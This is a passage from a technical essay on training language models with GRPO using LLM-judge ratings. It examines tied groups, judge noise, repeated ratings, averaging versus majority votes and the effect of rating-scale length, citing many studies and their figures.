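The drawback is that compression now weakens the update. Mishra and colleagues show that, without the division, the update's size is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. They also derive a limit on how many answers can have a large advantage. For example, if the judge's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, on average at most 22 percent of the answers in a group of eight can be more than half a point from the group mean.

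If the judge compresses the scores equally on every prompt, a higher learning rate can make up for it. Common optimizers such as AdamW do much of this automatically because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. Uneven compression is harder to correct. A prompt whose scores run from 2 to 10 will have about 20 times the influence of one whose scores run from 7.9 to 8.3, even if the judge ranks the answers equally well on both.

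Garg and Venkatesh noticed a similar weakening in training. They describe small advantages as a general difficulty with graded rewards, because updates can shrink when scores on hard problems cluster together. Their evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test a judge. The policy itself wrote the clustered ratings while learning to rate computer code, and they calculated the reward from those ratings and the known correct verdicts. The arithmetic would be the same for a judge's ratings.

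Tests of Dr. GRPO do not settle which version is better for a holistic judge. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared it with GRPO on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy, but it removes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) removed only the division by the standard deviation, on a non-maths task that trains a model to express how uncertain it is. This improved the results of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.06 on average.

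Bay and Yearick found that dividing by the standard deviation has both a drawback and a benefit. On Big-Math, it raises the share of the total update that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In their simulated training run, this extra weight helped GRPO improve on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. With a judge, however, the standard deviation may be low because the judge cannot distinguish the answers rather than because the prompt is hard or easy. There is then less reason to give the prompt extra weight.

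### A constant rating beside a test result

Developers can also combine a judge's rating with an automatic check. When the ratings cluster, the check largely determines the advantage, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows with a proof and an experiment.

They trained a planner, a model that writes the reasoning for a coding problem. A second model, the executor, does not change during training. It reads the reasoning and writes the program, which a set of tests then checks. The reward for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

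**reward = ½ × test result + ½ × quality score × improvement**

The improvement is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without any, each estimated from three attempts. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and normally comes from a reward model trained specifically to score reasoning. For comparison, Han and colleagues replaced the reward model with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge scored five aspects of the reasoning and then gave an overall score from 0 to 10. The reward used only the overall score, divided by 10.

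Suppose the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same quality score c. Let q be the executor's chance of passing the tests with a given piece of reasoning, and q₀ its chance without any. The average reward for that piece is:

**½q + ½c(q − q₀) = ½(1 + c)q − ½cq₀**

The last term and the factor ½(1 + c) are the same for the whole group, so subtracting the group mean removes the term and GRPO's division removes the factor. This leaves the ranking by q, which the test results already provide, so the judge adds nothing to it whether c is high or low.

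The actual judge came close to this extreme. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples, or 95.5 percent, even though its instructions allowed decimals. If that share applied to every prompt, every sample would get the same score in about 69 percent of groups of eight.

Han and colleagues tested the different rewards on four coding benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B as the planner. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

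| Reward used to train the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.49 |
| Test result only | 52.28 |
| Test result, plus prompted judge × improvement | 51.54 |
| Test result, plus trained reward model × improvement | 54.89 |
| Test result, plus trained reward model alone | 51.55 |

Replacing the trained reward model with the prompted judge lowered the score by 3.35 points and left the planner 0.7 points below one trained on test results alone. The proof explains why the judge did not help, but it does not explain why the planner did slightly worse with it. The few scores below the maximum may have been misleading, or the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance.

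The experiment doesn't show that ties caused the whole loss either. The trained reward model learned from 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several deliberately flawed ones, so its scores were probably more accurate as well as finer-grained. The last row of the table also shows that fine distinctions are not enough. When the reward model's score was added to the test result without the improvement factor, the planner again did slightly worse than with test results alone.

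### Counting tied groups

Ordinary training curves do not show tied groups, so He and colleagues propose tracking the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of groups in a training step whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. In their main experiments, which trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the rate averaged between 28 and 45 percent.

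They also compared 245 training runs that differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. The rate of tied groups over the first 100 steps explained 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy, and runs with a rate 10 points higher had a final accuracy about 3 points lower. The rate is therefore a useful early warning, but the comparison does not show that ties caused the difference. Small models, for example, tend to have more tied groups on hard problems, and would do worse on a maths test anyway.

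Reducing ties does not always improve training. When He and colleagues sampled answers more randomly, the tie rate fell from 46 to 8 percent, but accuracy was highest at moderate randomness. Very random sampling varies the answers partly by making some of them worse.

The measure can be applied to a judge's ratings, but it will miss much of what goes wrong. It counts only groups in which every rating is the same, so it does not count a group with seven 8s and one 7. With decimal scores, it could be close to zero even for a judge that hardly distinguishes between answers, because scores of 8.01 and 8.02 do not tie.

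*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, instead tracks the share of individual answers whose advantage is between −0.1 and +0.1. That share grew during training, and most of the groups with the least variation had an average reward close to the maximum. This fits the concern that an improving policy will reach the top of a judge's scale. The measure also misses some ties. In a group of seven 8s and one 7, the tied answers have an advantage of +0.38, so they don't count as near zero.

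### Adding made-up rewards

He and colleagues also propose Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), a way to learn from tied groups. When many groups tie, AVSPO adds made-up rewards to each tied group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. These rewards don't correspond to any answers and serve only to move the mean away from the real rewards.

If all eight answers are right, each has a reward of 1, and the made-up rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding four of them (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2) lowers the mean to 0.83 and gives each real answer an advantage of +0.62. If all eight answers are wrong, the made-up rewards are slightly above zero, and each real answer gets a negative advantage. Training therefore encourages or discourages all eight answers together.

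With this method, the share of tied groups that still gave no signal fell to between 11 and 18 percent, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points over GRPO. In a similar experiment on coding problems, with automatic tests as the reward, the gain was 3 points.

The method probably wouldn't work as well with a judge. It gives every answer in a tied group the same advantage, so it can't identify the best of eight answers that were all rated 8. That shared advantage only reflects whether the group as a whole is good or bad. A correctness test can establish this, but a rating of 8 can't unless someone decides which ratings count as good.

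The formula also does not work on a 1–10 scale. It treats any tied group with a reward above zero as a success, and every rating on that scale is above zero, so the unchanged formula would encourage eight answers rated 2 as strongly as eight answers rated 9. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, handling only the all-wrong groups raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and handling only the all-right groups raised it by 2.2. The larger gain came from the all-wrong groups, and identifying such groups from a judge's ratings requires a threshold. He and colleagues leave rewards of this kind to future work.

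### Dropping and resampling tied groups

A simpler remedy is to leave tied groups out of the update. Their advantages are zero, but if the software averages over all groups in a step, including them makes the update smaller.

Dropping groups leaves fewer to learn from. Dynamic sampling, part of a method named DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), makes up for this by generating more groups than it needs and discarding the tied ones. He and colleagues compared these approaches on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, again with right-or-wrong rewards:

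| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | Accuracy on MATH (competition maths) | Answers generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Drop tied groups | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| Dynamic sampling | 65.8% | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 69.7% | 74.1% | 1.0× |

Dropping the tied groups achieved roughly two-thirds of dynamic sampling's gain on MATH without extra compute. On GSM8K, the first three methods scored within one point of each other, less than the variation between repeated runs.

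The extra computation that dynamic sampling needs depends on the share of groups that tie. If 44 percent tie, the policy has to generate 1 / (1 − 0.44), or about 1.8, groups for every one that it keeps. A judge that gives 90 percent of answers an 8 would give nearly the same figure. Checking maths answers takes little computation, only 0.3 percent of the computing time in one of He and colleagues' runs, but a judge has to read every extra answer. If the judge reasons before it rates, judging could take up a large part of the total computing time.

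Dynamic sampling keeps only groups whose rewards differ, and that difference also means less when the rewards come from a judge. When a reliable program marks some answers right and others wrong, the answers differ in correctness, but a judge can give equally good answers different ratings because its ratings are inconsistent.

Suppose that all the answers to one prompt are equally good, but the judge randomly gives an 8 to 70 percent of them and a 7 to the rest. A group of eight answers will contain both ratings, and so pass the filter, 94 percent of the time. On another prompt, the judge consistently gives an 8 to 90 percent of answers and a 7 to the 10 percent that are worse. Those groups pass only 57 percent of the time. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the rating differences are pure noise in 62 percent of the groups that pass.

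Ordinary GRPO has the same bias, because tied groups contribute nothing there either. Dynamic sampling uses more computation to fill the batch with untied groups, but it does not make those groups noisier. The judge's consistency therefore limits how useful the filter can be.

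## Judge noise and repeated ratings

A tied group wastes compute but leaves the policy unchanged. A difference that comes only from judge noise can be worse, because GRPO trains the policy on it. If eight answers are equally good but one gets a 7 and the rest get an 8, training makes the answer with the 7 less likely, just as if the judge had found a serious mistake in it.

Random noise in a judge's ratings matters little if the real differences between answers are much larger. Several research groups have checked whether this is the case by having a judge rate the same answers many times. Averaging repeated ratings is also the most direct remedy for noise, since random errors partly cancel. But it requires running the judge several times per answer, and it doesn't reduce errors that the judge makes every time.

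### How the division magnifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the sum of the answer's true quality and a random error. The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly the variance of the quality plus the variance of the error. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the square root of this total, so the advantages in every group have a variance of one. The closer the answers are in quality, the more of that variance comes from error, until error accounts for most of it.

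*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives a lower bound on the random error in the update from one prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on that prompt, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound if nothing else changes.

Li and colleagues also tested training without the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, using finely graded scores from a trained reward model as rewards. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on the creative-writing part of a second test, Arena-Hard. The division made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, which contain no noise. These results fit the argument, but a reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so its errors differ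 from those of a judge whose scores vary between calls.

### How much the ratings vary

Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges each rate every answer ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and zero means always taking the most likely one.) For each answer, they counted how many of a judge's ten ratings matched its most frequent rating. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched it 70 to 80 percent of the time. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama3 8B matched it only 40 to 50 percent of the time, which is not far above the 38 percent or so expected from a judge that picks one of five ratings at random.

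This measure treats a change from 8 to 7 the same as a change from 8 to 2. It also covers only one answer at a time, so it does not show how often the noise changes the order of the answers in a group. To measure that order directly, Patel and colleagues took 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the policy write eight answers to each, and had their Qwen3 judge rate every answer 16 times at a temperature of 1. They calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings of the same items.

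To calculate W, treat each round of ratings as a separate judge that ranks the eight answers, and add up the 16 ranks that each answer receives. If every round produces the same order, the totals are 16, 32, 48 and so on up to 128. If the rounds have nothing in common, every total is close to the average of 72. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

**W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))**

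Here m is the number of rounds, n is the number of answers, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. The standard version adds a correction for tied ratings. W is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none.

The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds of ratings by the same judge. Some prompts had far lower values. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, but they did not test this.

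For some answers, the 16 ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5. This is close to the maximum on a 1–10 scale and means that roughly half of the ratings were at each end. The split may be partly due to the rule that any broken requirement earns the lowest rating. When it is unclear whether a statement is false, the judge may alternate between a 1 and a high rating.

W measures the judge's noise relative to the differences between the answers. That ratio is what matters for GRPO, but a low W does not prove that the judge is bad or show whether a better one would help. If the eight answers are equally good, even an excellent judge will rank them differently each time.

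In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They had a judge score one group of answers once, and then many times over. Scores varied about as much between different answers as between repeated ratings of the same answer. A single round of scores already contains noise, so if the two spreads were exactly equal, noise alone could account for all the apparent differences between the answers. The published figure covers only one example query, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as training makes the answers more alike, and they replace separate ratings with a tournament of comparisons.

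Judges can be noisy even when they have only three options. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three judge models read pairs of conversations and choose the better one or call a tie. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the pairs.

### Separating opinion from luck

The eight made-up answers from the first section, A to H, show how much of a group's variation can be luck. Their expected scores range from 7.6 to 8.4 and have a variance of 0.062, which reflects differences in how the judge rates the answers on average. Drawing each rating at random adds noise. If the judge gives an answer a 7 with probability p and an 8 otherwise, the variance of its rating is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 for A, which gets a 7 in 40 percent of calls, and zero for D, which always gets an 8. The average of this variance over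 the eight answers is 0.149.

**share of variance that reflects the judge's opinion = 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.149) ≈ 30%**

The other 70 percent is luck. A typical draw contains one 7 and one 9. If C gets the 7, E gets the 9 and the other six answers get an 8, the advantages are −2.0 for C, +2.0 for E and zero for the rest. Based on the expected scores, E is barely above average and its advantage should be +0.25. The best answer, H, should get +1.45 and the worst, A, should get −1.75, but both get zero.

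Averaging several ratings of each answer reduces the noise but leaves the differences in expected score intact. With n ratings per answer, the variance of the noise falls to 0.149 / n:

| Ratings averaged per answer | Variance of the noise | Share of variance that reflects the judge's opinion | Chance that the advantage has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 30% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 63% | 92% |
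| 8 | 0.019 | 77% | 97% |
| 16 | 0.009 | 87% | 99.7% |

The last column applies to an answer whose expected score is one standard deviation above or below the group mean. It uses a formula that Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive for GRPO. An answer's observed distance from the mean is its true distance, plus its own error, minus the average error of the group. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that they do not reverse the sign is:

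**chance of the right sign = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))**

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio (here 0.062 divided by the variance of the noise), G is the group size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Single whole-number ratings do not follow a normal distribution, so the 76 percent in the first row is only a rough estimate.

The first few extra ratings help most. Going from one rating per answer to four raises the share that reflects the judge's opinion by 33 percentage points, while going from four to 16 adds 24. The number of ratings needed also rises quickly as the answers become more alike. If the expected scores were half as far apart and the noise in each rating stayed the same, it would take 16 ratings to reach the 63 percent that four achieve here.

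### Averages and majority votes

There are several ways to combine repeated ratings. An average can take values between the whole numbers, which breaks ties. If A gets six 7s and ten 8s in 16 calls, its average is 7.625. As the number of ratings grows, the averages approach the expected scores, which are different for all eight answers. (When the judge rates without reasoning first, a system can calculate the expected score from the token probabilities in a single call.)

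A majority vote takes the most frequent rating, so the result is always a whole number on the original scale. With more ratings, it approaches the judge's most likely score, which is 8 for every answer in this group. The whole group ties 13 percent of the time when the judge rates each answer once, and at least 47 percent of the time with a majority vote over 16 ratings. This share keeps rising with more votes. Majority voting here removes the judge's real preference for H over A along with the noise.

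When Kwok and colleagues judged the two database attempts 100 times, both attempts received the same integer score in most runs, and the successful attempt scored higher in the rest. Averaging the scores over all the runs therefore ranks the successful attempt higher, but a majority vote over the verdicts is a tie.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared ways of combining ratings on BiGGen-Bench, a collection of varied tasks with human scores. The judges rated each answer five times on a 1–5 scale. The table gives the correlation with the human scores when the judge's prompt contained a reference answer and full scoring criteria:

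| Judge | One rating, no random sampling | Majority vote | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o without written reasoning | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

Yamauchi and colleagues also tried judge prompts without the reference answer, without the criteria, and without either. In all 12 combinations of judge and prompt, the average matched the human scores best, and its correlation with them was 0.007 to 0.049 higher than the majority vote's. Their explanation is that when a judge's ratings are split between 4 and 5, the average can be 4.5, while a majority vote or median has to be one or the other. However, the correlations cover answers to many different prompts, so they do not show how much averaging improves the order of similar answers within one group.

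Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar advantage for averaging when they combined ratings from five rewordings of the same judge prompt. Across three datasets, the averages correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the majority vote. Accepting a rating only when more than half of the five prompts returned it gave a higher correlation, 0.55 to 0.63, but on tasks with more than two possible ratings, only 59 percent of cases met that condition. A training run that used this rule would have to drop the remaining answers or score them another way.

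Majority voting is safer than averaging when the noise consists of rare but large errors. Suppose an answer gets fifteen 9s and a single 1. Its average is 8.5, while the majority vote gives it a 9. If the other answers in the group average between 8.6 and 8.8, averaging ranks this answer last because of one low rating. That ranking is a mistake if the judge misread the answer in that call, but not if it was the only call in which the judge noticed a real error.

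Averages can also create very small differences, which GRPO then enlarges. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this problem in a model trained to recommend items, where the reward depends on how many people named the recommended item. If all the other recommendations in a group match nobody's choice, one that matches the choice of a single person out of 40 gets the same advantage as one that matches the choice of all 40. The paper describes this enlargement as a worst case. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training with averaged rewards became unstable after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the method also controlled output length.

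Averaging a judge's repeated ratings can let a single rating produce a large advantage in GRPO. Suppose a judge rates eight answers sixteen times each. Seven answers get only 8s, and the eighth gets fifteen 8s and one 9, so the averages are 8 and 8.06. GRPO gives the eighth answer an advantage of +2.65 because of one rating out of 128. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be only about +0.05. Using each answer's majority rating instead of its average would produce a tie, which may be the better result.

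### Repeated ratings during training

Patel and colleagues tested majority voting in full training runs with 1, 8, 16 and 32 ratings per answer, using the same policy, prompts and judge as in their noise measurement. Their baseline was MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. They evaluated each trained policy by its win rate against the untrained policy on the 805 Alpaca-Eval prompts, corrected for answer length.

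The win rate was 53.2 percent with one rating per answer, was highest at 54.6 percent with 16, and fell slightly with 32. The gain of 1.4 points equals about 11 of the 805 prompts, which is small enough to be chance.

The average training reward rose from 7.93 to 8.32 as the number of ratings increased from one to eight, and then levelled off. Part of this rise may come from the voting itself. If a judge usually gives an answer an 8 but occasionally gives it a 1, single ratings average less than 8, while the majority vote is almost always 8. The reward can therefore increase even if the answers do not improve.

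These runs are weak evidence about repeated ratings in general. Majority voting discards the intermediate values that made averaging better in the comparisons with human scores, and Patel and colleagues did not train with averages. MaxRL also lacks the division that magnifies noise in GRPO, so GRPO might benefit more from cleaner ratings.

Each training step uses 64 prompts with eight answers each, so it takes 512 judge calls with one rating per answer and 8,192 with 16. Patel and colleagues note that a judge call often costs more than generating the answer, and they use this expense to argue for changing the advantage formula instead of collecting repeated ratings. With one rating per answer, their formula achieved a higher win rate than the baseline did with 16.

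It may also be better to spend the extra calls on new prompts, because random errors average out across prompts as well as across repeated ratings. In the eight-answer example, 16 ratings per answer reduce the total variance of the rewards only to about a third, from 0.211 to 0.072, because the differences between the answers remain. Rating 16 times as many groups once each takes the same number of judge calls but reduces the random variation in the average update to about a sixteenth. However, the policy then has to write 16 times as many answers, so repeated ratings make more sense when answers are long and take much more compute to generate than to rate.

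### Errors that every rating shares

Averaging removes only the errors that change from one call to the next. If a judge prefers long answers, all 16 ratings of a long answer will tend to be too high, and so will their average. With less noise, the policy can learn the judge's preference more reliably. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean removes general leniency but not this bias, because the bias raises some answers' ratings more than others.

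A judge can be very consistent and still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges rate 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with the average of nine human ratings.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human ratings | Average score compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
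| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points higher |

The low correlations would probably matter to GRPO, though the high averages would not. Since the three scores were nearly always identical, averaging them could hardly improve the result. The people agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.967), so the disagreement came mainly from the judges.

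Setting the temperature to zero makes ratings more consistent but not more accurate. In one of Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, three judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Without sampling, each judge was 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than its average single run with sampling. A majority vote over three sampled runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run.

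The wording of the judge's prompt causes error even at zero temperature. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five identical runs had a kappa of 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 with a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then kept the temperature near zero and used five rewordings of each prompt that human reviewers considered equivalent. For holistic ratings on a 1–10 scale, the kappa was only 0.28. Repeating one prompt would not have revealed this disagreement. Combining ratings from several wordings can reduce it, although the researchers did not check whether the benefit came from the different wordings or from having more ratings.

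Ratings also vary with the wording of the answer. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order or the phrasing but not the plan itself. Three judges rated these versions on a 1–10 scale at zero temperature, and also rated each original plan five times. Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical texts the same rating. But for medium-quality plans for five people, its ratings of the different versions had a variance of 1.72, so they typically differed from their average by more than a point. In reinforcement learning, every answer in a group has its own wording, so this error looks like a difference in quality, and rating the same texts again will not remove it.

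Repetition also fails when the judge always returns the same number. If every answer in a group gets sixteen ratings of 8, every average is 8 and the group still ties. The noise in the eight-answer example was useful because A's occasional 7s and H's occasional 9s revealed which answer the judge preferred. Gemini-3-Flash at zero temperature has no such noise, so 15 more calls on the same text would only repeat the first rating.

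## Scales with more points

When a judge returns the same number every time it rates an answer, repeated ratings can't break ties, but a longer scale might. A judge that gives two answers a 4 out of 5 could give them a 7 and an 8 out of 10. Longer scales reduce ties, but the new differences are useful only if they reflect differences in quality. If the judge breaks ties at random, it makes GRPO's training signal noisier.

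### From five points to ten

Girrbach and colleagues had their twelve judges rate the same pairs of answers on a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale. They classed a pair as correct if the answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating, tied if both answers got the same rating, and wrong otherwise. The last column of the table counts half of the ties as correct, the expected result of breaking them by coin toss.

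| Judge | Scale | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with ties split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 62.8% |
| | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 63.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 60.4% |
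| | 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% | 61.0% |

With Llama3 70B, the longer scale raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 11.1 points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by only 4.3. With Qwen3 32B, the increases were 12.7 and 10.8 points. InternLM2.5 20B lost half of its ties, but its wrong pairs rose slightly more (17.8 points) than its correct ones (17.4 points), about what breaking those ties at random would produce. These are net changes, so they don't show how many pairs, if any, a judge ordered correctly on the short scale but tied or ordered wrongly on the long one.

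A longer scale therefore helps only to the extent that the judge can use the extra points. Llama3 70B seems to make finer distinctions than five points can express, while InternLM2.5 20B mostly does not. Averaged over the twelve judges, ties fell by a third, but accuracy with ties split at random rose by only 0.6 points, and for five judges it fell slightly.

In GRPO, breaking a tie wrongly does more harm than leaving it. In a group of two answers, a tie gives both an advantage of zero, while any difference in ratings gives the higher-rated answer +1 and the other −1. The average push towards the better answer is therefore proportional to the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. For Qwen3 32B, the longer scale raises this difference by 7 percent, from 25.6 to 27.5 percentage points, but increases the random variation in the push by 24 percent. For Llama3 70B, the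 push grows by 16 percent and the variation by 11 percent. Judged by the ratio of push to variation, the longer scale improves the signal from Llama3 70B and worsens the one from Qwen3 32B, although it makes both judges more accurate.

The comparison does not test scale length alone, because the ten-point prompt also has its own descriptions of the ratings. In the version printed in the paper, the instruction is still to give an integer between 1 and 5, although the prompt describes ten levels. This may be a misprint, since most ratings on that scale were between 7 and 9.

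Girrbach and colleagues' other tests also show small gains. On ten collections of answer pairs, seven judges were on average 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate with the ten-point scale, again with ties broken at random. In another test, five judges scored answers by 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-Mini ranked the same answers for reference. This test is closer to GRPO because the judge has to order many answers to one prompt, though answers from 22 models probably differ more than answers from one policy. With the ten-point scale, the rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini rose from 0.36 to 0.40 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.35 to 0.38 for Phi-4. It did not change for Llama-3.3 70B or Prometheus, and fell from 0.42 to 0.40 for Selene.

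### Scores that contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested scales of 5, 10 and 100 points. Each judge scored answers one at a time and also compared them in pairs, using about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The paper reports that the conflict ratio, the share of pairs for which the scores and the comparison disagreed, fell consistently as the scale grew longer.

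The table gives their figures for the shortest and longest scales. It also shows the effect of expected scores, which are often combined with long scales.

| Judge | 5 points | 5 points, expected score | 100 points | 100 points, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% | 22.60% |

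(The paper does not state outright that the 100-point column leaves out expected scores. It probably does, since the full method, which combines the two changes, has lower ratios.)

These results look better for long scales than Girrbach and colleagues' do, but the measure is biased towards long scales. A tied score counts as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so a judge can lower its conflict ratio by breaking ties at random. If 10.4 percent of pairs were conflicts caused by ties, breaking those ties by coin toss would make half of them agree with the comparison and lower the ratio by 5.2 points. The ratio fell by the same amount when Llama-3.1-8B used the 100-point scale. The conflict ratio alone therefore can't show whether the longer scale captured more of the judge's opinion.

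Wang and colleagues also trained two models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They selected the pairs using either five-point scores or expected scores on a 100-point scale. On AlpacaEval 2, the 100-point expected scores raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.1 to 20.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8 to 18.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains are small, and some or all of them may come from using expected scores rather than from the longer scale. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a 100-point scale would affect GRPO's advantages.

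### Round numbers

A 100-point scale has fewer than 100 useful values if the judge avoids most of them. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a 1–100 scale. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. Ratings of 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby values such as 92, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five.

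Later work found the same pattern with other models and tasks. In *CBEval* (2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and its grades clustered on multiples of five. The most common grade was 65 rather than 90 or 95, so the most common round number can vary.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gives newer evidence from scales with unusual limits. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5 percent of the scores were exactly 7.0, which is 80 percent of the way up the scale. On an ordinary five-point scale, the most common score was the maximum. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the researchers also converted scores from several scales to a 0–100 range and compared them with scores given on a 100-point scale. The two differed by more than ten points for 15.9 percent of scores on a scale from 3.0 to 4.0, and for 59.2 percent on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, which is equally wide but has no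 round number at the top.

Judges can also favour numbers that aren't round. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used a scale with half points to mark essays from the Thai bar exam. In the 15 marks compared across graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5s and 7.5s. In a larger set of 150 marks, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses of the essays, but it used the scale almost as a pass or fail.

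In Gondara and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, a 0–100 scale gave judges only two to three times as many effective levels as a 1–5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many values. The extra levels still reduce ties, but a scale of about ten points might achieve much of that reduction if the judge used all ten.

### Which length agrees best with people

Stureborg and colleagues compared several scales by how well GPT-4's ratings agreed with experts' ratings of the same summaries. Besides whole numbers, they let the judge add "strong" or "weak" to a rating from 1 to 5, or rate in steps of about a third. The table gives the average Kendall correlation over four qualities, such as coherence and relevance:

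| Scale | Possible ratings | One rating | Average of ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with "strong" or "weak" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in thirds | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With one rating per summary, the ten-point scale did best and the 100-point scale did worse than several shorter ones. With ten ratings averaged, the scales were nearly equal. This suggests that scale length mattered mainly because longer scales break more ties, which averaging also does. But Stureborg and colleagues took the single ratings at temperature 0 and the repeated ones at temperature 1, and they think the higher temperature may explain why averaging lowered agreement on the ten-point scale. The models are also old, and current judges may handle long scales better.

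In a more recent comparison, judge models agreed with humans most closely on the shortest scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six judge models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average judge score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

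This doesn't mean that five-point scales are best for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers and not how many values a judge could choose from.
- Averaging six judges breaks most ties, so the results show little about how often one judge would tie.
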